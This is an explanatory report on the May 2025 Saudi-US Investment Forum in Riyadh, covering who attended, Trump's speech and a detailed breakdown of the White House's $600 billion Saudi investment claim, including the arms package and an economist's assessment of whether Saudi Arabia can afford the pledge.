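# The Saudi-US Investment Forum of May 2025: setting, attendees and pledges

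## What the forum was, who attended and what Trump said

The Saudi-US Investment Forum was a one-day, invitation-only business conference in Riyadh on 13 May 2025. Saudi ministers and the heads of Saudi state companies met American cabinet members and the chief executives of many large American technology, finance and defence companies, and President Donald Trump closed the day with a speech. The White House published a fact sheet to coincide with the forum, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), which announced a Saudi commitment to invest $600 billion in the United States.

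The forum took place on the first day of Trump's four-day Gulf trip. On 14 May he was to attend a meeting of the Gulf Cooperation Council, the bloc of six Gulf monarchies, and then fly to Qatar. The last stop, on 15 May, was Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to the itinerary in Fox Business' *American CEOs Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Larry Fink join Trump* (2025). He was not scheduled to visit Israel. A Reuters report, published in L'Orient Today as *Trump says US to lift Syria sanctions, secures $600 billion Saudi deal* (2025), described the trip as focused more on investment than on Middle Eastern security. It was the first major foreign trip of Trump's second term, and he had also begun his first term's foreign travel in Riyadh, in May 2017. The Trump Organization, run by his two oldest sons, was developing real estate in all three countries on the trip, including a tower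 in the Saudi city of Jeddah, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump lays out Mideast vision as he looks to revamp US approach* (2025).

### What each side wanted

Trump gave a reason for starting in Riyadh when he met Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's de facto ruler, that afternoon. In the official record, *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With Crown Prince Muhammad bin Salman* (2025), he recalled having to decide which country to visit first, then thanked the prince for the jobs that Saudi spending would create in the United States. *Trump and MBS tout $1 trillion pledge as details remain elusive* (Dlouhy, Lowenkron and colleagues, 2025), a Bloomberg report, quotes Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who similarly said that Trump looks to the rich Gulf states and their state investment funds as a source of capital for America.

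Saudi Arabia also needed capital for Vision 2030, the crown prince's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil, which still brought in 62% of government revenue in 2024. The programme includes very large building projects, among them Neom, a planned city on an area the size of Belgium. Bloomberg News put the likely cost of the prince's ambitions at close to $2 trillion. Much of the work runs through the Public Investment Fund (PIF), which the crown prince chairs. The PIF is the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of money that buys companies, shares and property.

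The government also wants foreigners to pay for part of the programme through foreign direct investment, which gives a foreign owner lasting control or influence over a business. Building a factory or buying a large stake in a company counts, but buying shares or bonds purely as a financial holding does not. Saudi Arabia aims to attract $100 billion a year by 2030. Dlouhy and colleagues report that it attracted $20.7 billion in 2024, the lowest figure since 2020. The United States was already the largest source, according to Economy Middle East's *Saudi-U.S. Investment Forum kicks off*.

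Each government wanted investment from the other country, and they held one conference for both purposes. Nearly all of the day's headlines, however, were about Saudi money going to America.

The crown prince stood to gain public recognition as well as money. In 2022, President Joe Biden had greeted him with an awkward fist bump to avoid being photographed shaking his hand, because American intelligence had concluded that the prince ordered the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Three years later, the prince stood beside an American president and shook hands with a line of famous executives in front of the cameras. Ali Shihabi, a Saudi commentator who was at the palace, advised Bloomberg's reporters to look past the dollar values to the ties that the visit was creating.

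Many of the papers signed during the visit were memorandums of understanding, statements of intent that, unlike contracts, usually do not bind either party to spend anything. After Trump's 2017 visit, a newspaper fact check preserved in the Cato Institute's press clippings found that the vast majority of the announced commercial deals were memorandums or letters of intent. Even so, Deutsche Bank attributed a 4.16% rise in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia the day after the 2025 forum to a memorandum announced by Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, as Magid, Saini and Mills reported for Reuters.

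### The day in Riyadh

Saudi F-15 fighters escorted Trump's plane into Riyadh, where the crown prince met it on the tarmac. The Circuit's *MBS tells Trump in Riyadh he'll try to invest $1 trillion* called the tarmac greeting unusual. After coffee at the airport, the two men went to the Royal Court at Al Yamamah Palace, where they received a line of guests and had lunch with more than thirty American business figures.

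The remarks about jobs came at about 2:40 p.m. Trump added that the executives would "walk away with a lot of checks" and urged the prince to raise the $600 billion to $1 trillion. The two leaders then signed more than a dozen agreements between their governments. The New York Times' *Trump Cites $600 Billion in Saudi Deals, but Real Figure Appears Lower* (2025) listed a letter of intent on defence capabilities and memorandums on energy, on mineral resources and with the Justice Department. Smaller items included plans for a Saudi satellite to fly on NASA's Artemis II mission and for the National Zoo in Washington to build an exhibit for the endangered Arabian leopard.

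The conference had been running since nine in the morning a few miles away, at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center. The PIF, Aramco, the mining company Maaden and other state-owned firms sponsored it. Khalid Al-Falih, the investment minister, opened it by repeating the $600 billion figure. The forum's printed *Program At-a-Glance* (2025) gave artificial intelligence (AI) about the same weight as several other subjects. AI had 70 minutes of the main stage before lunch, with a 20-minute conversation between officials followed by a 50-minute panel on data centres and AI applications. Finance and manufacturing also had 70 minutes each, and energy had 90. The afternoon included presentations on Expo 2030 and the 2034 football World Cup, both of which Saudi Arabia will host, and roundtables on healthcare, venture capital and the security of critical infrastructure.

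Before speaking, Trump toured a hall of models of Saudi development projects with the governor of the Public Investment Fund and the head of Aramco. Executives waited in armchairs while loudspeakers played songs from his election rallies. The event was scheduled to end at 6:30 p.m., but Trump did not begin speaking until 6:34. Afterwards the crown prince hosted a state dinner for him at Diriyah, the birthplace of the first Saudi state.

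### Who was there

Press lists of attendees differ, mostly because they mix people the organisers invited, people who went to the palace and people who were at the conference centre.

Reuters saw a planning note before the forum, and GDN Online printed names from it, including Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The Hill's *Here are the big business leaders at Trump-Saudi meeting* reproduced the White House's list of 32 guests for the palace lunch. The sources for the conference are the programme, which names some speakers, and the accounts of reporters in the building.

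| | Named in reports of the planning note | On the White House lunch list | At the conference centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia | no | yes | on stage |
| Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX | yes | yes | on stage |
| Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon | no | yes | speaker |
| Larry Fink, chief executive of BlackRock | yes | yes | on stage |
| Jane Fraser, chief executive of Citigroup | yes | yes | billed as a speaker; accounts differ |
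| Stephen Schwarzman, chief executive of Blackstone | no | yes | billed as a speaker; accounts differ |
| Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir | yes | yes | billed as a speaker; present |
| Ruth Porat, president of Alphabet and Google | yes | yes | billed as a speaker; present |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | yes | yes | in the audience |
| Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta | yes | no | no sign of him |

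Zuckerberg almost certainly did not attend. Arab News' *All eyes on investment forum at heart of Trump visit to Riyadh* (2025) had relayed American reports that he was poised to attend, and some later lists include him. But he is not on the lunch list or among the programme's featured speakers. Neither The Circuit nor The New York Times mentioned him among the people in the hall, and reporters were unlikely to overlook him.

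The lunch list is not fully reliable either. It included Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder who supported Trump's opponent in 2024, but Hoffman's chief of staff said he was not in Riyadh. It also left out Patrick Soon-Shiong, the owner of the Los Angeles Times, although Fox Business' *Trump-Saudi lunch with business leaders includes some critics of the president* (2025) included a photograph of him waiting at the Royal Court next to Altman.

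Accounts most often get Altman's attendance wrong. He was at the palace, and Nusca (2025) reported in Fortune's technology newsletter that both Altman and Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, were at Trump's speech, but he was not one of the programme's featured speakers. The Circuit reported that Fraser and Schwarzman were at the forum, while Dlouhy and colleagues reported that they were at events around it. The roundtables beside the main stage may explain the difference.

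The American government sent Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks told the audience that America should want its allies to build on American AI technology. Huang announced on stage a chip deal with Humain, a new AI company that the PIF owns.

Musk was still a special government employee, a temporary status due to end on 30 May, but he also promoted his companies that day. In an eight-minute conversation with Abdullah Alswaha, the Saudi minister of communications, he thanked the kingdom for approving his satellite internet service, Starlink, for ships and aircraft, and said he would like to bring Tesla's self-driving taxis there. The Guardian's *Elon Musk shows he still has the White House's ear* (2025) reported that a Saudi fund had helped his social media company X refinance its debts a few weeks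 earlier.

Most of what Musk said about AI concerned robots. Tesla's humanoid robots had danced to "YMCA" for Trump and the crown prince. Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk lauds Saudi approval for Starlink's use* (2025) reported his argument that economic output is productivity per person times the number of people, so if robots can stand in for people, output has no obvious limit. He concluded that the world economy could grow tenfold and that everyone might have a "high" universal income instead of a basic one. He also warned of risks if people managed the change badly. The New Republic, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Musk insisted on joining the trip after learning that his rival Altman was going.

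Fink said Saudi Arabia was no longer only an exporter of capital but also a destination for it. Rai, in *Trump in Saudi Arabia*, also reported Fink's view that the kingdom and the United States both relied too heavily on public investment, and that investors around the world held too much of their money in America. Fink expected markets to be volatile for 90 days and then reach a new equilibrium. Schwarzman said Blackstone's $40 billion partnership with the PIF had earned a 17.5% compound return.

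### Trump's speech

Trump spoke for 48 minutes. According to the official transcript, *Remarks at the Saudi-United States Investment Forum in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia* (2025), he began by thanking the royal family and then turned to "a place called America". He spoke at length about his domestic record, saying that illegal border crossings were down by 99.999%, military enlistment was at a 30-year high, there were 464,000 new jobs and no inflation, and new investment since the election exceeded $10 trillion. He also gave his electoral college result and the number of counties he had won.

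In a short passage on business, Trump looked for Huang in the room, thanked him for a promised $500 billion of investment in the United States and said, "Tim Cook isn't here, but you are." Cook, the head of Apple, had declined to join the trip. Trump then said that "with this trip" he was adding over $1 trillion in investment and purchases of American products. Dlouhy and colleagues thought he meant Saudi Arabia alone, but his words fit the three-country tour at least as well, and The New York Times reported that he had told his advisers he wanted more than $1 trillion from the whole trip. He also cited Saudi purchases of $142 billion of American military equipment, and named Amazon, Oracle, AMD, Uber, Qualcomm and Johnson & Johnson as companies with multibillion-dollar deals that week.

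Trump then praised the Gulf. He said that industries other than oil now made up most of the Saudi economy for the first time. That can be true even if oil still supplies most of the government's revenue, but much of the non-oil activity depends on government spending that oil pays for. Trump credited the region's own people for its new cities. He said the "so-called nation builders" had "wrecked far more nations than they built", and he named Kabul and Baghdad as places where Western planners had spent trillions and failed.

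This was the speech's main statement of policy, and Trump returned to it later. He said too many American presidents had thought it was their job to look into the souls of foreign leaders and punish their sins. He said that judging was God's job, and that his own was to defend America and promote stability, prosperity and peace. Trump did not mention Khashoggi, but the crown prince was at the front of the audience and the connection was fairly clear.

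Trump said that he wanted a deal with Iran, that he did not believe in permanent enemies, and that Iran could have a much brighter future without a nuclear weapon. He warned that the offer would not last forever and threatened to drive Iranian oil exports to zero if the country's leaders refused it. American and Iranian negotiators had just held a fourth round of talks. But American aircraft struck Iranian nuclear sites later that year, and by May 2026 Trump was talking to the region's leaders about what should follow a war with Iran.

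He also expressed his "fervent hope" that Saudi Arabia would soon join the Abraham Accords, agreements his first administration brokered in 2020 under which the UAE, Bahrain and Morocco, among others, established normal relations with Israel. Saudi Arabia has long made recognition of Israel conditional on a Palestinian state along the lines of Israel's 1967 borders, and recognition is unpopular with the Saudi public. The New York Times reported silence in the hall. Dlouhy and colleagues took one of his lines, "that's the way it's going to be", to mean that Saudi entry was settled. In the transcript, the line ends a sentence that begins "But you'll do it in your own time", so he was saying that the Saudis would choose when to join. They still had not joined a year later. According to Axios' *Trump asked Muslim leaders to join Abraham Accords after Iran war ends* (2026), when Trump raised the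 subject again on a call with leaders of several Muslim countries in May 2026, the line went so quiet that he jokingly asked whether they were still there.

The audience responded far better when Trump announced that he would end American sanctions on Syria to give the country "a chance at greatness". Rebels had overthrown its ruler, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024, and the Gulf states wanted Washington to deal with the new government of Ahmed al-Sharaa, a former insurgent. Trump said he had discussed the matter with the crown prince and President Erdoğan of Turkey. Star Tribune's *Trump says U.S. will end sanctions on Syria* described a standing ovation, and OPB (2025) reported that the crown prince led the applause and put his hands on his heart. "Oh, what I do for the Crown Prince," Trump said. He met al-Sharaa in Riyadh the next day and received him in the Oval Office in November, as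 Arab News' *Remembering Trump's historic Riyadh speech as crown prince visits US* (2025) recounted. The Syria announcement had the clearest consequences of anything in the speech, although it was unrelated to investment in the United States.

Trump never mentions artificial intelligence by name in the transcript. He comes closest when he thanks Huang and talks about Nvidia's share of the chip market, and when he describes Riyadh in passing as a future "high-tech capital". The government's subject index for the speech includes semiconductor manufacturing but not AI. The index for *Remarks at the United States-Saudi Investment Forum*, his speech at a second forum in Washington on 19 November 2025 (the November forum), does include AI. An index is only a rough guide, but the full text of the May speech is consistent with it. The talk of AI in May came from the executives, the ministers and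 Sacks.

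## What the White House counted towards $600 billion

The crown prince first offered the $600 billion on 22 January 2025, almost four months before Trump landed in Riyadh, in a phone call congratulating Trump two days after the inauguration. The state-run Saudi Press Agency reported that he intended to expand the kingdom's "investments and trade" with the United States by $600 billion over four years, and possibly by more. Gambrell (2025) noted in *Saudi crown prince MBS tells Trump that kingdom plans to invest* that the agency did not say where the money might go.

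On inauguration day, Trump told reporters that he would probably make his first foreign trip to Saudi Arabia if it bought another $450 billion or $500 billion of American products, with something added for inflation. The crown prince offered a mixture of purchases and investment, but by 23 January Trump was describing the offer as investment alone. In his address to the World Economic Forum in Davos, archived by The American Presidency Project, he said Saudi Arabia would be "investing at least $600 billion in America" and that he would ask the crown prince to "round it out to around $1 trillion".

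The White House kept Trump's version in its May fact sheet, which described an intention to expand investment and trade as a "commitment to invest in the United States". In his opening speech, Saudi Arabia's Al-Falih also treated the $600 billion as investment, according to Saudi Gazette's *Al-Falih* (2025).

### What drops out with the word "trade"

The White House put the full $600 billion on its website as foreign investment. Dale objected in *Fact check*, a CNN article from autumn 2025, that Saudi purchases of American goods are exports, not investment in the United States. A Saudi company that builds a factory in Michigan brings capital into the country and owns the factory afterwards, while one that buys an American gas turbine pays the manufacturer and takes the turbine home. Such purchases do support American jobs, and they are what Trump had asked for in January.

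Trade includes American imports, so Saudi oil sold to American refineries could also count towards the pledge. The White House put trade in goods between the two countries at $25.9 billion in 2024, almost half of it American imports from Saudi Arabia. At that rate, existing trade alone would total about $104 billion over four years, roughly a sixth of the pledge.

Whether this existing trade counts depends on the wording of the pledge, which differs between reports. Bloomberg Government's *Saudi Crown Prince Makes $600 Billion Pledge to Trump* (2025) described an expansion *by* $600 billion, which would come on top of the existing trade. Prothom Alo's *Saudi crown prince vows huge trade, investment boosts in call with Trump* quoted a Saudi foreign ministry statement about expanding investment and trade *to* $600 billion, which would include the existing trade and so be much easier to achieve.

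If the whole $600 billion were investment, it would be more than sixty times the total Saudi direct investment in the United States in 2023, which the White House put at $9.5 billion. The 2023 figure leaves out purely financial holdings.

### The priced items

The White House attached prices to ten deals, including three investment funds that the table combines in one row.

| Item | $ billion | Direction |
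|---|---|---|
| Military equipment and services | 142.0 | Saudi purchase from American firms |
| Technology investment by Google, DataVolt, Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Uber | 80.0 | Investment "in both countries" |
| Data centres and energy infrastructure, by the Saudi developer DataVolt | 20.0 | Investment in the United States |
| GE Vernova gas turbines and other energy equipment | 14.2 | Saudi purchase from an American firm |
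| Three funds: energy (5), aerospace and defence technology (5), sport (4) | 14.0 | Investment mainly in the United States |
| Intravenous fluid plants, by Shamekh IV Solutions | 5.8 | Investment at least partly in the United States |
| Boeing 737-8 aircraft for the Saudi leasing company AviLease | 4.8 | Saudi purchase from an American firm |
| Engineering services by Hill International, Jacobs, Parsons and AECOM | 2.0 | Saudi purchase from American firms |
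| **Itemised total** | **282.8** | |

Axios' *Trump claims victory on squishy Saudi investment promises* reached the same total. The White House did not sort its list by direction, so the last column and the subtotals that follow are this report's own calculations, based mostly on the White House's descriptions of the deals.

Saudi purchases from American firms come to $163 billion, or 58% of the itemised total. Another $80 billion is investment that the companies will divide between the two countries in unstated proportions. That leaves at most $39.8 billion of investment wholly or mainly in the United States, less than 7% of the headline $600 billion. The remaining $317.2 billion is not itemised.

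Even $39.8 billion is a high estimate of the investment in the United States. Shamekh's $5.8 billion is for a global plan whose first plant will be in Saudi Arabia, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Shamekh SIV Solutions Announces $5.8B Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Plan*. The White House said only that the three funds had "a strong emphasis on U.S. deployment", so some of their money may go elsewhere. Without Shamekh and the funds, only DataVolt's $20 billion remains, and the White House said that company was "moving forward with plans".

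The $80 billion item least fits the headline of a Saudi commitment to invest in the United States. Five of the six companies named in it are American, so it probably includes American money going to Saudi Arabia. The sixth is DataVolt, and the fact sheet does not rule out that its $20 billion is counted both in this item and separately.

Some of the prices are also doubtful. Boeing (2025) announced the same day that AviLease had ordered 20 aircraft, with options for 10 more. Airlines and leasing companies usually pay far less than the advertised price. A Bloomberg report in Stars and Stripes used valuations from Ishka, an aviation consultancy, to put the order at about $1.5 billion instead of $4.8 billion, assuming AviLease takes up all the options.

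A few of the deals were made before the administration took office. The New York Times found that Jacobs had announced its work on Riyadh's new King Salman International Airport in August 2024, and that AECOM had already won its contract for Qiddiya City, a huge entertainment development. Both are in the $2 billion engineering item, which is too small to affect the total much, but they show that the White House was willing to count work already under way. This matters more for the arms package, where there is no list of contracts to check.

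### $300 billion, $600 billion or $1 trillion

Three totals circulated on the day of the forum. The White House announced $600 billion, while the organisers counted 145 deals worth more than $300 billion, a figure they displayed on signs at the conference. Dlouhy and colleagues reported that both leaders claimed $1 trillion, and took the gap between the figures as a sign that the announcement did not stand up to scrutiny.

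The crown prince's speech makes the three numbers look less contradictory. In the translation in Leaders MENA's *Saudi Crown Prince*, he said the two countries were working on "partnership opportunities worth $600 billion", including agreements for more than $300 billion announced at the forum. A second phase in the coming months would complete the remaining agreements and raise the total to $1 trillion. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia signs deals worth more than $300bn with US* reported the speech similarly. Earlier, at the palace, Trump had said he knew the $600 billion would become a trillion, and the crown prince had answered only, "We're working on that, sir."

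He did not describe the money as Saudi investment in America either. The benefits he listed included jobs in the kingdom, more local industry and a larger Saudi economy. A few hours earlier, Trump had told him that the visit probably meant 2 million jobs in the United States.

Trump was less responsible for the $1 trillion claim than the coverage implied. The figure in his speech, which probably covered all three countries, included foreigners "buying our products", so his description was more accurate than his government's fact sheet. Dlouhy and colleagues also quoted him as boasting about $1 trillion that "We did this in essentially two months." In the transcript, he says this earlier, in a passage about $10 trillion of new investment that is not specifically about Saudi Arabia.

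The White House had described the deals in its fact sheet as "just a few of the many" that Trump had secured, and officials told The New York Times that more would be forthcoming. When Axios asked for a fuller breakdown, the White House declined to give one but repeated the $600 billion figure. Axios suggested that the missing deals might include Nvidia's sale of chips to Saudi Arabia, which Huang had announced at the forum but which is not among the priced items.

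"Just a few" is hard to believe as an explanation for the missing $317.2 billion. The fact sheet listed a deal for $2 billion of engineering work, so the White House would presumably have included larger deals if it had them. The Saudi count also suggests this. In November 2025, Al-Falih put the commitments announced during Trump's visit at $307 billion, Zawya reported. If he was counting the same deals as the White House, the fact sheet left out only about $24 billion of them. The rest of the $600 billion was still to come, and EnterpriseAM's *The Kingdom commits USD 600 bn in US investments* described it that way at the time. The promise of further deals was therefore a fair reply, but it contradicts the fact sheet's statement that the package had already "built to more than $600 billion".

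Three days after the forum, the White House claimed more than $2 trillion in deals from the Gulf trip. Its breakdown still included the entire $600 billion, according to Boak (2025) in *Middle East investment promises balloon to $7 trillion*. By the following Tuesday, Trump was saying the trip's total would probably reach $7 trillion.

The White House gave a third reply in the autumn, when Dale asked about the $8.8 trillion of investment announcements on its website. Kush Desai, a spokesman, called the questions "pointless and pedantic nitpicking" and predicted that new factories would embarrass the press. Desai was defending the whole list, not just the Saudi entry, and did not address the specific objections on the record. The objection is hardly pedantic in the Saudi case, because purchases make up more than half of the itemised total.

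### The arms package

One item, nearly $142 billion of American weapons, training and military services, makes up half of the itemised total. The White House called it "the largest defense sales agreement in history" and said the two countries had signed it. But the defence document in The New York Times's list of the day's signings was a letter of intent, and later in the fact sheet the White House referred to "sales that we intend to complete".

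It sorted those sales into five categories:

- air force and space capabilities
- air and missile defence
- maritime and coastal security
- border security and land forces
- information and communication systems

The White House announcement of the $142 billion defense deal did not name any weapons, quantities or delivery dates. When Bloomberg reporters asked for these details, the White House, the Pentagon and the Saudi embassy did not immediately respond, and the State Department referred the questions back to the White House, according to *US-Saudi $142 Billion Defense Deal Sparks Questions, Few Answers* (2025).

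The same report quoted Bruce Riedel, a former American intelligence official at the Brookings Institution, who estimated the Saudi defence budget for 2025 at $78 billion. "But the numbers don't add up," Riedel said. Spread evenly over the four years of the pledge, $142 billion would be $35.5 billion a year, or about 45% of a budget that also has to pay for soldiers, fuel and purchases elsewhere. A longer schedule would be more plausible, but the White House did not give one.

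The $142 billion package was also larger than all of Saudi Arabia's open orders under Foreign Military Sales, the programme through which the American government sells weapons to other governments. The White House valued those orders, which had built up over years, at more than $129 billion. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much of the package was new. *Major Arms Sales*, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's official list of proposed sales, includes $3.5 billion of air-to-air missiles for Saudi Arabia on 2 May, eleven days before the forum, and $78.5 million of torpedoes on 3 January, when Biden was still president. Either sale could be part of the package.

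Trump had made a very similar announcement, for $110 billion, in Riyadh in May 2017. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Fact Sheet* (2017) described that package as "intended sales" and listed possible future purchases under a memorandum of intent. A newspaper fact check from the time, included in the Cato Institute's clippings, explained that $110 billion was the value of what the United States had offered, not of what Saudi Arabia had agreed to buy. The Obama administration had already offered six of the sales, together worth just under $24 billion.

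In a government-to-government arms sale, the State Department first approves a possible sale and notifies Congress, giving a price estimate that is usually high. If Congress does not block the sale during its review period, the two governments can sign a letter of offer and acceptance, which is the actual agreement to buy. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, found that the notifications for Saudi Arabia between 2017 and 2025 came to $34.6 billion, and completed sales to about $30 billion. The American government also authorised up to $12.9 billion of sales that weapons companies negotiated directly with Saudi buyers.

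About 27% of the $110 billion became completed government sales in eight years. Adding every notification and every authorised commercial sale at its maximum value raises the figure to 43%. At those rates, the 2025 package would produce between $39 billion and $61 billion.

This is only a rough guide, and it may be too pessimistic, because Biden suspended some weapons sales to the kingdom during those eight years and Trump is unlikely to do so. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute also told Bloomberg to expect actual gains in missile defence, where the kingdom has large needs and American companies have much to sell. Dana Stroul, a former Pentagon official, said the five categories had long been part of Saudi modernisation plans. That makes the purchases more likely, but it also means the kingdom might have made many of them without the forum.

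The White House made more specific announcements in November. Its second *Fact Sheet* (2025) said that Trump had approved a package including future deliveries of F-35s, and that Saudi Arabia had agreed to buy nearly 300 American tanks. The State Department then approved two possible sales worth $1 billion, half of it for training army helicopter crews and other aviation staff, according to Al Defaiya's *US Approves Two Possible Military Sales to Saudi Arabia Worth $1 Billion* (2025). Both sales were at the congressional notification stage, when Saudi Arabia can still decide to buy less.

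## Whether Saudi Arabia could pay, and what has followed

Saudi Arabia has to find the money whether it buys American weapons or builds American factories. In *Distinguishing Myth From Reality*, written soon after the crown prince's phone call in January 2025, the economist Tim Callen did the calculations and concluded that the kingdom was unlikely to meet the pledge. Callen used to work for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and is a visiting fellow at the Arab Gulf States Institute, a think tank.

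### Callen's test of the pledge

Spread over four years, $600 billion is $150 billion a year. Callen put that at 14% of Saudi Arabia's annual GDP, 40% of its export revenue and just over half of its total spending on imports. In 2024 the United States supplied only 9% of the kingdom's imported goods, compared with 23% from China.

He then separated purchases from investment. On what he called an optimistic assumption, American exports of goods and services to the kingdom would grow by 10% in every year of Trump's term and total $125 billion. He thought that contracts signed during the term but fulfilled over a longer period would add little. The other $475 billion would have to come from new investment.

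Callen counted all American exports towards the pledge, including those Saudi Arabia would have bought anyway. On his figures, these would come to about $98 billion over four years without any growth, so if the pledge means an increase of $600 billion, only about $27 billion of the $125 billion counts towards it. However, he left out Saudi sales to America. Including them at the 2024 level given by the White House would cut the $475 billion to about $424 billion, which is not enough of a reduction to make the pledge affordable.

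### Where the rest would come from

A country's current account is roughly what it earns from the rest of the world, through trade, investment income and transfers, minus what it pays out. In 15 of the 18 years before Callen wrote, Saudi Arabia had a surplus, which gave it spare foreign money to invest abroad. But the IMF was forecasting deficits for 2025 to 2028, almost exactly the period of the pledge. In simplified form:

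new American assets = current account balance + sales of other foreign assets + money raised from foreigners

When its current account is in deficit, the kingdom has to fund both the deficit and the new investment by selling foreign assets it already owns, borrowing, or selling Saudi assets to foreign buyers. The trade and investment halves of the pledge also conflict. If Saudi Arabia buys more from America without buying less from China or elsewhere, its current account gets worse and it has less to invest.

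Callen expected the kingdom to do some of each. He calculated that if it relied only on moving existing foreign assets, over 80% of them would end up in the United States. That result depends heavily on how much Saudi money is already in the country. The Saudi finance minister, Mohammed Al-Jadaan, had claimed more than $770 billion, out of total foreign assets of about $1.5 trillion. Moving another $475 billion would raise the American share to 83%. Callen's own estimate from the available data was only $490 billion, which would bring the share to 64%. Even then, Saudi investors would have to move nearly half of the foreign assets they hold outside the United States.

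Borrowing is easier, within limits. In *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective* (November 2025), Callen judged that investors still wanted Saudi debt because the public sector owed relatively little, though their demand was not unlimited. He also judged that the PIF had some attractive assets to sell, but that a weak Saudi stock market could complicate the sales.

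Vision 2030 needs the same money. Callen pointed out in early 2025 that the PIF had just said it would invest more at home and less abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a huge increase in investment in the United States. If the crown prince put the American pledge first, he would have to delay or shrink projects he has made central to his rule.

Much depends on the oil price. At the time of the forum crude sold for about $62 a barrel, and Dlouhy and colleagues cited an estimate that the Saudi government needed at least $96 to balance its budget. Cheap oil also hurts the current account, which is a separate balance. Trump had nonetheless asked Saudi Arabia and OPEC, the oil exporters' group, to lower the price in the same Davos address in which he asked for $1 trillion. *Saudi Arabia's $600 billion promise to the U.S* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the price fell from $79 in January to about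 $65 by mid-May, after OPEC announced production increases. Maya Senussi of Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, told Ivanova that the pledges would probably be only partly fulfilled within four years because of lower energy prices and the kingdom's domestic priorities.

### The $450 billion precedent

Trump says that Saudi Arabia agreed to buy $450 billion of American products during his first term. Callen found from American trade data that the United States exported $92 billion of goods and services to the kingdom from 2017 to 2020, about a fifth of the claimed amount and less than the $110 billion exported in Barack Obama's second term. The pandemic explains only part of the shortfall, because annual exports in 2017–19 were on average nearly $4 billion lower than in the Obama years. Over the previous 25 years, the United States had exported a total of $455 billion to Saudi Arabia.

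Callen also tried a much broader definition that included Saudi purchases of American shares, bonds and other financial assets. Over the four years from 2017 to 2020, the kingdom added roughly $200 billion to its foreign assets of all kinds. If the whole increase had gone to America, which he thought unlikely, the total would still have been under $300 billion.

Ali Shihabi, who had advised reporters to look past the dollar values, cared more about the growing "web of ties" between the two countries. Callen agreed that these ties were growing. He expected the kingdom to buy more from America in fields including defence, technology, construction, health and education, and to invest more there to acquire skills and technology. Even if the ties matter more than the $600 billion, that doesn't make the figure more believable.

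### From $600 billion to almost $1 trillion

The crown prince had said at the forum that a second phase would take the total to $1 trillion. On 18 November 2025, during his first visit to the United States since 2018, he said in the Oval Office that the two countries would increase the $600 billion to "almost $1 trillion of investment, real investment and real opportunity". He said the agreements they were signing would "create a lot of investment opportunities", according to CNN's rush transcript, *Trump Meets With Saudi Crown Prince At White House* (2025). He replied "Definitely" when Trump asked whether the $600 billion would now be $1 trillion.

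The White House recast this as a Saudi decision to increase "investment commitments in the United States" to almost $1 trillion, and added in *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* that the money would "flow directly into American communities". The crown prince had not said that. In Rev's version of the exchange, *Saudi Crown Prince at White House*, he spoke of investment opportunity "between both countries", which would include American money going to Saudi Arabia. The transcripts published by CNN and Senate Democrats (2025) break off before those words.

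Michael Ratney of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, also noticed the difference in *Saudi Arabia's Mohammed bin Salman Got a Lot from Trump*. He wrote that creating opportunities does not necessarily mean investing in America, and that the crown prince had given no time frame. He called the result "a trillion-dollar soundbite". Ratney makes the prince sound a little more evasive than he was, since the prince had answered a direct question with "Definitely". But he is right about the time frame, which the January pledge had at least set at four years.

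A reporter then asked whether the kingdom could afford $1 trillion with oil in the mid-$60s a barrel. The crown prince answered that the investments were not "fake opportunities" to please Trump, and cited the roughly $50 billion Saudi Arabia would soon spend on computer chips. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Saudi Crown Prince says $1tn US investment pledge fits kingdom's business strategy*, reported this as a defence of the pledge, but the crown prince's example of investing in America was a purchase of chips for "our needs in Saudi Arabia".

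Something similar had happened a few minutes earlier, when Trump asked a factory manager from GE Vernova to describe how Saudi investment had helped. The manager talked about more than $750 million that GE Vernova, an American company, was itself investing in the United States, partly to triple gas turbine output at a plant in South Carolina. Saudi orders make that expansion more worthwhile.

At the November forum the next day, Trump called it $1 trillion, without the "almost." He said he had just asked the crown prince, while they posed for a photograph, to make it $1.5 trillion. He also announced that companies were signing $270 billion of agreements and sales that day. Assuming no overlap with the $307 billion that Al-Falih counted from May, the two forums had produced $577 billion in announcements in six months, slightly less than $600 billion. That total includes any agreements that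 were not binding.

Callen compared the new total with the size of the Saudi economy. The table uses his yardsticks and adds the original pledge for comparison.

| Yardstick | Size, $ billion | $600 billion compared with it | $1 trillion compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi GDP, 2025 forecast | 1,230 | 49% | 81% |
| Total Saudi foreign assets | 1,600 | 38% | 63% |
| Central bank's foreign exchange reserves | 450 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
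| Annual capital investment in the kingdom | 370 | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| Annual Saudi oil exports | 210 | 2.9 times | 4.8 times |
| Annual American exports to the kingdom | 26 | 23 times | 38 times |

He concluded that $1 trillion would be extremely difficult to achieve, even over several years. In January, an analyst told Jewish Insider (2026) that the Saudis clearly "can't do it at the moment".

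### Trade and investment since the forum

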